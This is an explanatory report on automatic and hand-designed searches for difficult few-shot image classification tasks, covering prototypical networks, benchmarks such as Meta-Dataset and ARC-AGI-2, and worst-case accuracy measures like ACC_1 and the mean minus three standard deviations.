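# Automatic search for difficult few-shot tasks as a stress test of deep models

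## Few-shot tasks and what makes one difficult

In few-shot classification, a machine learning model must sort new examples into classes that were not in its training data, given only a handful of labelled examples of each class. The problem arises wherever labels are scarce or expensive, as with rare species, uncommon diseases or fraud. Researchers usually compare few-shot models by their average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of randomly drawn tasks, which can hide wide variation between tasks. *HARD-META-DATASET++* (Basu, Stanley and colleagues, 2023) reported that leading image classifiers averaged above 55% on a standard benchmark but fell to 22% on some of its tasks. Automatic search for difficult tasks is a form of stress test in which an algorithm looks for the tasks on which a model does badly, instead of relying on random draws to find them. Most of the work on such searches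 for image classifiers dates from 2021 to 2023.

### The parts of a task

*On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) gives an example of a task with five classes: snail, red pepper, bed, plain (the landscape) and telephone. The images come from CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in 100 classes. The five classes are among the 20 that the benchmark reserves for testing, so the model has seen no images of them during training.

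The model first receives one labelled image from each of five classes. These images are the support set, and the model adapts to the task using only them. It then classifies other images of the same classes, called the query set. Its score for the task is its accuracy on the query set, whose labels are used only for scoring. This is a 5-way 1-shot task, where "way" is the number of classes and "shot" is the number of support examples per class. Some papers call a task an episode.

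CIFAR-FS has 600 images of each class. Agarwal and colleagues split them at random into 400 candidates for the support set and 200 query images, so this five-class task has 2,000 candidates and 1,000 query images. The candidates form the search pool. A search deliberately chooses one of them per class for the support set, instead of picking at random as an ordinary evaluation does.

A neural network turns each image into a vector, called its embedding, and the model compares these vectors rather than the raw pixels. Training adjusts the network to place images of the same class near one another. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments with the stronger models, each embedding is a list of 2,560 numbers.

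### Two ways of adapting

The simpler way to adapt is to average. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represented each class by a prototype, the mean embedding of its support examples. If f is the network and Sₖ is the set of support examples of class k, the prototype is

cₖ = (1 / |Sₖ|) · Σ f(x), summed over the examples x in Sₖ.

The model assigns a query to the class with the nearest prototype. To get probabilities as well, it applies a softmax to the negative squared distances, which means that it exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

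p(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²).

The loss on a query whose true class is t is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to t:

loss = −log p(t | x) = ‖f(x) − cₜ‖² + log Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²).

The average of this quantity over the query set is the query loss, the usual measure of how hard a task is. It is more detailed than accuracy because it rises when a query comes close to the wrong prototype, even if the model still classifies the query correctly. The two measures mostly agree. Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and the inverse of the query loss on 600 tasks from each of two image collections.

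Squared distance makes the classifier linear in the embedding. In the expansion of −‖f(x) − cₖ‖², the term −‖f(x)‖² is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, leaving 2cₖ·f(x) − ‖cₖ‖². The boundary between two classes is therefore the flat surface halfway between their prototypes. In a 1-shot task, each prototype is the embedding of a single support image, so the class boundaries depend on only one image per class.

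Fine-tuning, the other way to adapt, changes the model's weights by gradient descent on the support set. Some methods train only a new final layer on top of fixed embeddings, and others update the whole network. Basu and colleagues updated the whole network, with 50 gradient steps per task, and compared this with prototypes, which don't require learning new weights. The shortage of data limits both approaches. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a 5-way 1-shot task requires fitting a classifier in 2,560 dimensions to only five points, and very different classifiers can fit five points equally well.

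How the network was trained beforehand is a separate matter. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the literature often confuses meta-learning with transfer learning. In meta-learning, researchers train the network on many practice tasks built from the training classes. In each task the model adapts to a support set, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the query loss. In transfer learning, the network is trained in the ordinary way on a large dataset and meets its first few-shot task only at test time. Prototypes work with either. In *META-DATASET*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained networks in the ordinary way and then used them to classify by prototypes. Meta-learning usually did slightly better than this when all the training images came from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but often did no better when they came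 from several datasets. Other comparisons are also mixed. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) cites Tian and colleagues (2020), who got the best accuracy by retraining only the last layer of a frozen network. It also cites Miranda and colleagues (2023), who found that a meta-learner did better when the data were highly diverse and a pre-trained model did better when they were not.

In both cases, much of the accuracy on a few-shot task comes from earlier training rather than the support set. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) compares models with and without earlier training across eight datasets. Earlier training on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points on average, and earlier training on a different dataset raised it by 23.75. A task may therefore be easy for one network and hard for another because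 the two were previously trained on different data.

### What counts as difficult

Basu and colleagues call a task difficult for a given model if the model, after adapting to the support set, does significantly worse on the query set than its mean over all tasks. They give no threshold for "significantly". The mean depends on the task distribution, the rule or probability law that generates the tasks. By this definition, if two models both score 40% on a task, the task is difficult for the one that averages 90% but ordinary for the one that averages 42%.

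A task that is difficult for one model may not be difficult for another, so this report distinguishes between selecting and tested models. The selecting model is the one whose loss or accuracy guides the search. A tested model is any model that researchers then score on the chosen tasks, which can include the selecting model itself.

The definition leaves the cause of the failure open, and there are at least four quite different causes.

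A task can be difficult because its classes resemble one another. The miniImageNet benchmark contains both house finches and robins, and a network that places them close together will confuse them whatever the support set. Basu and colleagues tried a sampling method by Bennequin and colleagues that controls how closely related a task's classes are. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, accuracy was 42.0% in the quarter of tasks with the closest classes and 62.7% in the quarter with the most distant ones. Triantafillou and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They found the expected pattern among ImageNet's training classes but no trend among its test classes, which they thought were not varied enough to show one.

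A task is also harder when it has more classes. Snell and colleagues found that prototypical networks identified handwritten characters from one example of each with 98.8% accuracy in 5-way tasks and 96.0% in 20-way tasks. Triantafillou and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on ImageNet as the number of classes rose. Part of the decline is due to chance, since a random guess is right 20% of the time with five classes and 5% of the time with twenty.

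Support examples may be correctly labelled but unrepresentative. Basu and colleagues built tasks from a collection of objects photographed from known angles. In some tasks, the support images showed each object from the side and the query images showed it from the front or back. Accuracy on these tasks was lower on average than when the viewpoints matched. A person may not notice the mismatch. Agarwal and colleagues found correctly labelled support images that greatly reduced accuracy, most of which looked like typical members of their class.

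Finally, some labels may be wrong. *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (Liang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the support images in 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with images from the task's other classes and left the labels as they were. The accuracy of a prototypical network fell from 68.27% with clean labels to 62.43%, 51.41% and 38.33% with one, two and three wrong images out of five per class. Removing the two wrong images, which left three good ones per class, raised accuracy from 51.41% to 62.60%. So about a third of the drop to 51.41% comes from having fewer good examples, and the rest from the wrong images, which pull the prototype away from its class. With two wrong images per class, accuracy was lower (47.77%) when both came from the same other class and higher (57.07%) when they came from classes outside the task.

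These causes call for different responses. Wrong labels need to be corrected, whereas any classifier is expected to become less accurate as the number of classes grows. The searches of Agarwal and colleagues and of Basu and colleagues keep the classes and the query set fixed and vary only the support set, so they look mainly for unrepresentative examples. They would also select a mislabelled image if the pool contained one that hurt accuracy, and the loss alone would not show whether an image was mislabelled or unrepresentative.

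### An example with nine support sets

The effect of the support set is easy to check by hand in a toy case where every embedding is a single number and there are two classes, A and B, with one shot each. The search pool has three candidates for A, at 0, 0.25 and 1.75, and three for B, at 2.5, 2.25 and 0.75. The query set has one example of A at 0.25 and one of B at 2.25, which are separate from the pool examples with the same embeddings. All the labels are correct. Each prototype is the support example chosen for that class, and the boundary is the midpoint between the two prototypes.

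There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible support sets:

| Support for A | Support for B | Midpoint | Accuracy | Query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 100% | 0.007 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 100% | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 100% | 0.331 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.375 | 100% | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 100% | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.368 |
| 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.125 | 100% | 0.331 |
| 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 100% | 0.368 |
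| 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0% | 2.127 |

In the last row, the A query at 0.25 lies 1.5 from the A prototype and 0.5 from the B prototype, so the model classifies it as B. The model misclassifies the B query in the same way. Eight support sets give 100% accuracy and one gives 0%, for an average of 88.9%.

The worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy that a stated procedure finds over a stated set of tasks. Here the procedure tries all nine tasks, so the worst case is exactly 0%. For larger sets of tasks, the figure depends on how well the procedure searches.

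Neither the A example at 1.75 nor the B example at 0.75 does much harm alone. The four sets that contain only one of them still give 100% accuracy, but their query loss is above 0.33, compared with less than 0.02 for the four sets that contain neither. The failing set, which contains both, puts the boundary at 1.25, as the best set does, but with the classes on the wrong sides. Swapping the labels of two good examples would also reverse the classes, and only inspecting the examples could distinguish the two cases.

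### The size of a real search

Drawing up such a table for a real task is impractical. With 400 candidates for each of five classes, the snail and telephone task has 400⁵ possible 1-shot support sets, or about 10¹³. Scoring each one means adapting the model and classifying 1,000 query images. Even at a million support sets per second, scoring them all would take nearly four months for just one choice of classes and one query set.

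More shots make the count far larger. There are about 8.3 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose five images out of 400, and the fifth power of that number gives roughly 4 × 10⁵⁴ possible 5-shot support sets. Basu and colleagues worked with even larger benchmarks, with tasks of up to 50 classes and search pools of up to 50,000 images.

Practical algorithms therefore search only a tiny fraction of the possible support sets. Agarwal and colleagues replace one support example at a time, and Basu and colleagues use a gradient to score every candidate in the pool at once. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst support set available.

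## Hard few-shot tasks built by hand

Researchers made few-shot tests harder by writing rules for how to build a task, both before they automated the search for difficult tasks and alongside it. A rule might require all the classes to be dog breeds, or all the support images to show an object from the side. Whoever writes the rule decides in advance what should make the tasks difficult, whereas with an automated search, researchers find difficult tasks first and work out the cause afterwards.

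### Meta-Dataset

Triantafillou and colleagues built the benchmark Meta-Dataset because they thought the two usual benchmarks, miniImageNet and Omniglot (1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets), could no longer separate good methods from mediocre ones. Every task in those benchmarks had the same number of classes and the same number of examples per class, and the test classes came from the same dataset as the training classes. The benchmarks also didn't account for how classes relate to one another, although telling a dog from a chair is a different problem from telling two breeds of dog apart.

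Meta-Dataset combines ten image datasets: ImageNet, Omniglot, and sets of aircraft, birds, textures, line drawings, fungi, flowers, German road signs and objects cropped from everyday photographs (MS-COCO). Each task takes all its classes from one dataset. The road signs and MS-COCO appear only in testing, to measure how well a model handles datasets it was not trained on.

For most of the datasets, a program randomly draws the number of classes, from 5 to at most 50, and then the classes themselves. Omniglot tasks use characters from a single alphabet. For ImageNet, the program picks a random category from WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, and uses the classes under it, or 50 of them if there are more. Narrower categories give tasks with more closely related classes.

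The number of images also varies. If class c has n_c images, each class in the task supplies

q = min(10, half the number of images in the smallest class, rounded down)

query images. The support set for the whole task has

|S| = min(500, Σ ⌈β · min(100, n_c − q)⌉)

images, where the sum runs over the classes and β is a random number between 0 and 1. The program shares these images out roughly in proportion to n_c, after multiplying each n_c by a random factor between ½ and 2. With ten classes of 60 images each and β = 0.5, a task has 10 query images per class and 250 support images. That is 25 support images per class on average, but one class may get about four times as many as another.

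The score for each dataset is the average accuracy over 600 random test tasks. A prototypical network trained only on ImageNet scored 85.3% on flowers, 68.8% on birds, 47.1% on road signs and 39.7% on fungi. No method was best on every dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues trained another network in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it on each support set. It scored 66.8% on road signs, almost 20 points more than the prototypical network, but 57.3% on birds, 11.5 points less.

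Such averages cover more variety than a single dataset does, but they don't show which property of a task makes a model fail. The fungi and flower datasets differ at once in how similar their classes are, how many classes they have and how many images each class has. Triantafillou and colleagues recommend also plotting accuracy against the number of classes in a task (way) and the number of examples per class (shot), which separates the effects of those two factors. They aimed for realistic variety rather than a worst case, and a task on which the model fails completely counts for only one six-hundredth of a dataset's score.

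### Classes that resemble one another

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Training*, kept the way and shot fixed and varied only how similar the classes were. They used a collection of sketches in which 608 classes fall into 34 superclasses, eight of them reserved for testing. For a semantically easy task, they took one class from each of five superclasses. For a hard one, they took all five classes from one superclass, adding classes from another if the first had fewer than five.

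They tested Meta-SGD, a meta-learning method that learns starting weights from which a network can adapt to a new task in a single gradient step. In the 5-way 5-shot setting, it scored 81.92% on the easy tasks, 67.46% on random ones and 58.59% on the hard ones.

Random sampling would almost never produce one of these hard tasks. The collection takes its classes from tieredImageNet, a photograph benchmark with 160 test classes. If those classes were divided evenly among the eight superclasses, about 22% of random five-class tasks would have every class from a different superclass, and only about one in 6,600 would have all five from the same one. An evaluation on 600 random tasks would probably include no tasks drawn from a single superclass.

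The average over random tasks can also understate an improvement. Zhou and colleagues trained a second version of Meta-SGD that gave more weight to easy tasks at first and to hard ones later. It gained 4.4 points on the hard test tasks but only 0.9 on the random ones. The gain on hard tasks is uncertain, because each score has a margin of about 2.7 points and the ranges overlap.

A hierarchy of concepts is only a rough guide to what a network confuses. For that second version, Zhou and colleagues therefore measured difficulty from the network's own embeddings. One of their measures is

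difficulty = 1 / (the smallest distance between any two classes in the task).

By this superclass rule, a whale and a shark make a task hard even if the other three classes are a dog, a desk and a church. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, ordering training by the rule raised Meta-SGD's accuracy from 63.90% to 64.64%, while weighting training by the best embedding-based measures raised it to 67.42%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule's division of tasks into strictly easy and strictly hard.

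Bennequin, Tami and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*, replaced the two categories with a graded scale. They had worked on industrial uses of few-shot classification that involved many similar classes, such as finding a tool in a merchant's catalogue or recognising the dishes on a cafeteria's menu. The usual tests involved few classes, and these were dissimilar. In a typical random task from tieredImageNet, a model had to distinguish a bathtub, a cabbage, a pizza, a cardoon and a schipperke (a breed of dog).

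Their scale uses a distance between classes in WordNet:

D(c₁, c₂) = 2 log |a| − log |c₁| − log |c₂|,

where a is the most specific category that contains both classes and |·| is the number of images in a class or category. Since all classes in tieredImageNet have the same number of images, the formula reduces to D = 2 log m, where m is the number of classes in the shared category. Bennequin and colleagues define the "coarsity" of a task as the average of D² over all pairs of its classes. The bathtub task has a coarsity of 85.1, the median for random tasks. With natural logarithms, a task has that value if every pair's smallest shared category contains about 100 classes. For a coarsity of 15.8, the figure is about seven classes. Tasks with a coarsity that low never came up in their random sample.

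Bennequin and colleagues wrote a semantic task sampler to produce them. It draws one class and then adds others one at a time, multiplying a candidate's probability by exp(−αD) for each class already in the task. With their α of 0.383, a class that shares a seven-class category with the first is nearly eight times as likely to come second as one that shares only a 100-class category. Another factor lowers the probability of classes that have already appeared often, so that classes with many close relatives don't dominate the test.

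They generated 5,000 such tasks and sorted them into quarters by coarsity. The accuracy of a prototypical network was as follows:

| 5-way tasks | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Random classes | 65.2% | 82.8% |
| Semantic sampler, all tasks | 53.1% | 70.8% |
| Quarter with the closest classes | 42.0% | 59.7% |
| Second quarter | 51.1% | 69.0% |
| Third quarter | 56.4% | 74.1% |
| Quarter with the most distant classes | 62.9% | 80.4% |

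Using five support examples per class instead of one raised accuracy by about 18 points in every quarter, but the gap between the top and bottom quarters stayed at about 21 points. Extra examples make an unlucky choice of support images less likely, so the steady gap suggests that the difficulty comes from the classes.

The 5-shot label that Basu and colleagues later gave their own tasks from this sampler is probably a mistake. Their accuracies nearly match Bennequin and colleagues' 1-shot results in the table and are far below the 5-shot ones.

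The six methods Bennequin and colleagues tested each scored 12 to 15 points lower with the semantic sampler than with random classes, and they ranked in much the same order in every quarter. The harder tasks therefore lowered the estimate of how well few-shot classification works but gave little reason to prefer a different method. Adding classes had a larger effect. On photographs from 1,604 classes of fungi, the best 5-shot accuracy was 66.8% with five classes and 19.6% with 100, where a random guess is right 1% of the time.

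### Support images that do not match the queries

The semantic sampler controls only which classes appear in a task and draws the images of each class at random. Bennequin and colleagues suggested that later work should also consider which images go into the support set. Basu and colleagues chose support images by rule in a side experiment, which produced the tasks with mismatched viewpoints mentioned earlier. They used three collections with annotations describing how each image looks. CURE-OR has a million images of 100 objects from controlled viewpoints. ORBIT consists of phone videos of everyday objects filmed by blind people, with notes on blur, framing, lighting and other flaws in each frame. For MS-COCO, they used the original photographs, each labeled with the number of objects in it.

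Each rule first fixes the kind of query image and then draws the support images either from a different kind or from a similar one:

| Collection | Query images | Mismatched support images | Matched support images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-OR | Front or back view | Side view | Front or back view |
| CURE-OR | Side view | Front or back view | Side view |
| CURE-OR | Top view | Front, back or side view | Top view |
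| ORBIT, clutter | Uncluttered frames | Cluttered frames | Uncluttered frames |
| ORBIT, flaws | Frames with no flaw | Frames with at least one flaw | Random frames, with random queries |
| MS-COCO | One object | More than three objects | One or two objects |

Basu and colleagues built 600 five-way, five-shot tasks per dataset and measured accuracy on them with a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet images without labels. Average accuracy was lower when the support and query images did not match. They show the drop in a chart but don't give its size in the text.

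The CURE-OR rules are the most convincing of these. In ORBIT and MS-COCO, the mismatched support images are always the cluttered or flawed ones, so accuracy might fall just because poor images make poor examples. Separating that from an effect of the mismatch would require the reverse test, with clean support images and flawed queries. CURE-OR has both directions, with side views as support images and front or back views as queries, and the reverse. If side views were merely less informative, they would also lower accuracy as support images in the matched tasks, and the effect would largely cancel out. The comparison for flawed frames in ORBIT has another weakness, since its matched tasks differ from the mismatched ones in their queries as well as their support images. The matched queries can include flawed frames, which are presumably harder to classify, so this probably makes the measured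 drop too small.

Such rules require annotations for every image. Meta-Dataset has none, and those for ObjectNet, a collection of images of objects in unusual positions and settings, are unpublished. Basu and colleagues also point out that designing the rules takes considerable human effort and that their list is not exhaustive.

### ARC-AGI-2: puzzles checked on people

A mismatch rule can produce tasks that nobody could solve, for example if every support frame is too blurred to show the object. One way to rule this out is to give the tasks to people, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) did with a set of hand-made puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2*. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The pairs serve as the support set and the new grid as the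 query, although the answer is a whole grid rather than a class label.

The designers aimed for particular kinds of difficulty. Some puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. Other puzzles require a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. In others, a cue such as the colour of an outline changes how the rule applies, or the solver must learn from the examples what a symbol means. The designers also tried to exclude puzzles that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of simple programs. In a 2020 competition on the earlier version, ARC-AGI-1, the teams between them solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly with variations on this method.

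The human testing was much more thorough than for ARC-AGI-1. Two people had tried that version's hidden puzzles, scoring 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This time, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle solved. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle in the final evaluation sets, and at least two solved it.

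Every puzzle is thus solvable, but a typical person could not necessarily solve them all. The designers removed puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, so the figure of 100% follows from the selection. Participants succeeded in 62% of all 13,405 attempts. Success was not clearly related to occupation or to experience of programming or mathematics, which supports the claim that the puzzles don't depend on specialist knowledge. Chollet and colleagues report an average time of 2.7 minutes per puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

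In May 2025, the best models scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. Later that year, the best entry in a public competition reached 24%, according to ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the benchmark. By July 2026, the best score on the foundation's results page was 92.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the competition used a different set of hidden puzzles and limited entrants to four graphics processors for 12 hours. But these differences in test conditions are too small to explain a rise of almost 90 points.

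The puzzles are as solvable for people as before, but they stopped being hard for the best models within about 14 months. Replacing them requires more design and human testing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation built the successor, ARC-AGI-3, from interactive environments in which the player must discover the goal without instructions, and again tested them on people, who can solve all of them. Reusing old puzzles can let entrants learn something about the answers from their scores. ARC-AGI-1 kept the same 100 hidden puzzles through four competitions, which gave entrants roughly 10,000 such scores.

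### Causes that nobody has written a rule for

People can write a rule for a cause of difficulty only if they have thought of the cause and have a way to pick out the images that show it. Agarwal and colleagues found harmful support images that look ordinary. These images meet neither condition, and a person looking through the pool would have had no reason to choose them.

A rule that captures a real cause of difficulty may still miss others. When Basu and colleagues drew classes with the semantic task sampler and then selected the support images automatically, accuracy was well below that with the sampler alone in all four quarters, including the one with the closest classes.

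## Sampling many random tasks and looking at the worst

One way to find difficult tasks is to draw many at random and look at those with the lowest scores. This doesn't require deciding in advance what makes a task difficult. Standard evaluations already score hundreds of tasks, so finding the lowest scores requires no extra evaluation. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, proposed reporting the worst score alongside the average. They argue that someone who uses a few-shot model in practice usually has one task and gets whatever accuracy the model reaches on it.

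That user can't easily tell whether the task is one of the bad ones. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2023) compared methods, such as cross-validation, for estimating a model's accuracy on a single task, and found that the estimates tend to have substantial errors with 20 or fewer examples per class.

### What the usual interval measures

Fu and colleagues tested LR-DC, a method that generates extra training examples for a new class using statistics from the training classes. On 500 random 5-way 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet, its accuracy averaged 68.96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.07% to 69.85%. Accuracy was 37.33% on the worst task and nearly 100% on the best.

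The interval is less than two points wide because it applies to the average. It is a range for the accuracy that LR-DC would average over an unlimited number of such tasks. High and low scores partly cancel out in an average, so the interval narrows as the number of tasks grows. Its half-width is

Z = 1.96 · σ / √n,

where n is the number of tasks and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy from one task to the next. Here Z is 0.89, half the distance between 68.07 and 69.85, which gives

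σ = Z · √n / 1.96 = 0.89 × √500 / 1.96 ≈ 10.2 points.

If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, accuracy on about 95% of tasks falls within 1.96σ of the mean, or between 49% and 89%. With 10,000 tasks instead of 500, the confidence interval for the mean would shrink to about ±0.2 points, but the range for a single task would stay the same.

Published few-shot results use between 500 and 10,000 tasks, so a narrow confidence interval may only mean that the researchers ran many tasks. Fu and colleagues compare two methods, MixtFSL and CGCS. MixtFSL has the wider interval (a half-width of 0.79 points against 0.20), even though its accuracy varies slightly less from task to task (σ of 9.87 against 10.20).

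The interval can be too narrow even for the average, because the tasks reuse the same images. Each of the 500 tasks takes 80 images (one support and 15 query images for each of five classes) from a test set of 12,000, so an image appears more than three times on average. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that such an interval accounts for the random choice of tasks but not of images. When they recomputed intervals without using any image twice, one classifier's result on a texture dataset with only 840 test images changed from 79.59 ± 0.52 to 84.00 ± 4.50. The worst score has the same limitation, since it is the lowest over 500 tasks drawn from the same 12,000 images in 20 classes.

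Papers still commonly report averages. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) uses 1,000 five-way tasks per dataset to test language models that accept images, and plots the running average with a band of one standard error.

### Ranking methods by their worst tasks

Fu and colleagues define ACC_1 as the lowest accuracy among the 500 tasks and ACC_10 as the average of the ten lowest. ACC_1 is therefore a worst-case accuracy whose search procedure is random sampling. They compared six published methods on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, listed here by average accuracy:

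| Method | Average (%) | σ (points) | ACC_1 (%) | ACC_10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-DC | 68.57 | 10.28 | 37.33 | 42.72 |
| CGCS | 67.02 | 10.20 | 38.70 | 44.00 |
| PT+NCM | 65.35 | 10.20 | 32.00 | 38.13 |
| S2M2_R | 64.93 | 9.18 | 37.58 | 42.87 |
| MixtFSL | 64.31 | 9.87 | 30.67 | 35.07 |
| Negative-Cosine | 61.72 | 10.12 | 24.27 | 36.13 |

The averages come from each method's own paper, which is why the figure for LR-DC differs slightly from 68.96%.

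LR-DC has the best average but comes third on both worst-case measures, while S2M2_R rises from fourth to second. Fu and colleagues stress that S2M2_R is 3.64 points behind LR-DC on average but 0.25 points ahead in the worst case. That lead is small, because each task has 75 query images and one image is worth 1.33 points. S2M2_R and PT+NCM are a better example because their averages are less than half a point apart, but S2M2_R is 5.6 points higher on ACC_1 and 4.7 points higher on ACC_10.

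In this literature, "worst" can also refer to a class within a task. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (2024) takes the lowest class accuracy in each task and averages these accuracies across tasks. A model can score badly on this measure without failing any task as a whole, for example if it always confuses one class with another and gets the other three right.

### The mean minus three standard deviations

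A training algorithm can't easily raise ACC_1 directly, because the worst task is known only after the model has adapted to all 500. Fu and colleagues therefore use a substitute, μ − 3σ, where μ is the average accuracy and σ is the standard deviation across tasks. In a Gaussian, only 0.135% of values lie more than three standard deviations below the mean. For LR-DC, the formula gives 68.96 − 3 × 10.15 = 38.5%, close to the observed worst score of 37.33%.

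How close the lowest accuracy is to μ − 3σ depends on the number of tasks sampled. If accuracies are Gaussian, an average of 0.7 out of 500 fall below μ − 3σ, so the lowest tends to be near that value. Out of 10,000, about 13 or 14 do, and the lowest is well below it.

For accuracies that are not Gaussian, Fu and colleagues fall back on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation:

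Pr(accuracy ≤ μ − kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

With k = 3, the bound is 10%, so up to about 50 of 500 tasks could score at or below μ − 3σ, where the Gaussian predicts fewer than one. The bound also doesn't limit how far below that line those tasks fall, so the worst score could be very low.

In their own results, μ − 3σ usually overestimates ACC_1. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, it was too high for all ten methods they list, by between 2.5 and 12.5 points. They acknowledge that the formula is far from a perfect substitute.

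The formula works even less well for more accurate models. *Instance-based Max-margin for Practical Few-shot Recognition* (2023) reports the same measures for a small vision transformer that averaged 93.4% on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, with a σ of 6.1. The formula gives 75.1%, but the worst of 500 tasks scored 61.3%, more than five standard deviations below the mean. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, only about one standard deviation above this model's mean, so the distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of low scores.

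### A remedy and its effect

To raise μ and lower σ, Fu and colleagues changed how they fine-tune a pre-trained network on the support set.

Their first change, stability regularisation, penalises the network for changing too much. At each step they draw 256 of the earlier training images and compare the embedding f(x) from before fine-tuning with the current one, g(x). The loss they minimise is

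classification loss − 0.1 · cos(f(x), g(x)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. The aim is to stop a few support images from overwriting what the network learned earlier. The other changes are to fine-tune only the last group of layers and the final classifier, and to train four copies of the model per task, each with a different quarter of the earlier training images in the penalty. The copies' predicted probabilities are then averaged to classify the queries.

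With their largest network, these changes together had the following effect on miniImageNet:

| | Average | σ | ACC_1 | ACC_10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-shot, before | 67.86 | 9.89 | 37.58 | 42.87 |
| 1-shot, after | 69.59 | 9.64 | 40.52 | 44.94 |
| 5-shot, before | 84.57 | 6.50 | 58.66 | 66.21 |
| 5-shot, after | 85.97 | 6.42 | 63.48 | 66.74 |

The worst scores improved, but mostly because average accuracy rose. In the 1-shot case, μ − 3σ rose by about 2.5 points, of which 1.7 came from the higher average and 0.75 from the smaller spread. With two of the three smaller networks tested, the 1-shot σ actually increased, although ACC_1 still rose by two to three points. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, the full version of the method had a lower ACC_1 than S2M2_R (34.96% against 35.74%).

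### How much the worst score depends on chance

The expected minimum falls as researchers draw more tasks. For Gaussian accuracies with LR-DC's mean and standard deviation, it falls as follows:

| Tasks drawn | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | Expected lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 53% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 43% |
| 500 | 3.0 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 30% |

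ACC_1 values are comparable only when they come from equal numbers of tasks. Two laboratories could test the same model and report worst-case accuracies of 38% and 30% just because one drew 500 tasks and the other 10,000. ACC_10 has the same problem, but researchers can fix it by averaging over a fixed percentage of tasks instead of a fixed number. Ten tasks out of 500 are the worst 2%, and the average of the worst 2% stays roughly the same however many tasks researchers draw.

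Random sampling is an inefficient way to search for difficult tasks. In the table, going from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 lowers the expected minimum accuracy by only six points. Agarwal and colleagues' directed search reaches lower accuracies. Unlike a directed search, though, random sampling shows how rare such tasks are.

ACC_1 also varies a good deal between samples of the same size. If accuracies are Gaussian with a σ of ten points, a new draw of 500 tasks would typically move ACC_1 by three to four points, ACC_10 by about 1.6 and the average by less than half a point. Fu and colleagues call the worst-case measures more stable than the average, but they mean that ACC_1, ACC_10 and ACC_100 put the methods in almost the same order. Some agreement is inevitable because the very worst tasks count towards all three. Even so, the bottom two of the six methods compared swap places between ACC_1 and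 ACC_10. Fu and colleagues used the same 500 tasks for every method, which makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove the noise.

*Instance-based Max-margin for Practical Few-shot Recognition* adds one training technique to ten combinations of model and dataset. In the 1-shot setting, the change in ACC_1 ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 7.5, while the change in ACC_10 ranged only from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 2.4.

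Some of the noise comes from the query images. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) separates a task's true accuracy, measured with unlimited queries, from the accuracy measured on a limited number. For LR-DC, the σ of 10.2 points splits into a true spread of about 8.7 points and query noise of about 5.2 (their squares add up to σ²). The lowest of 500 measured scores probably belongs to a task that is hard and also had unlucky queries. If both parts are Gaussian, a task measured at 37.33% has a true accuracy of about 46% on average.

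Scoring each task on more queries would reduce this error, and *Tiny models from tiny data* notes that this takes negligible computation compared with adapting the model. MiniImageNet has 600 images per class, so a 1-shot task could use 599 queries per class instead of 15. Researchers could also rescore just the worst tasks on fresh queries before reporting them.

### Whether a hard task is hard for other models

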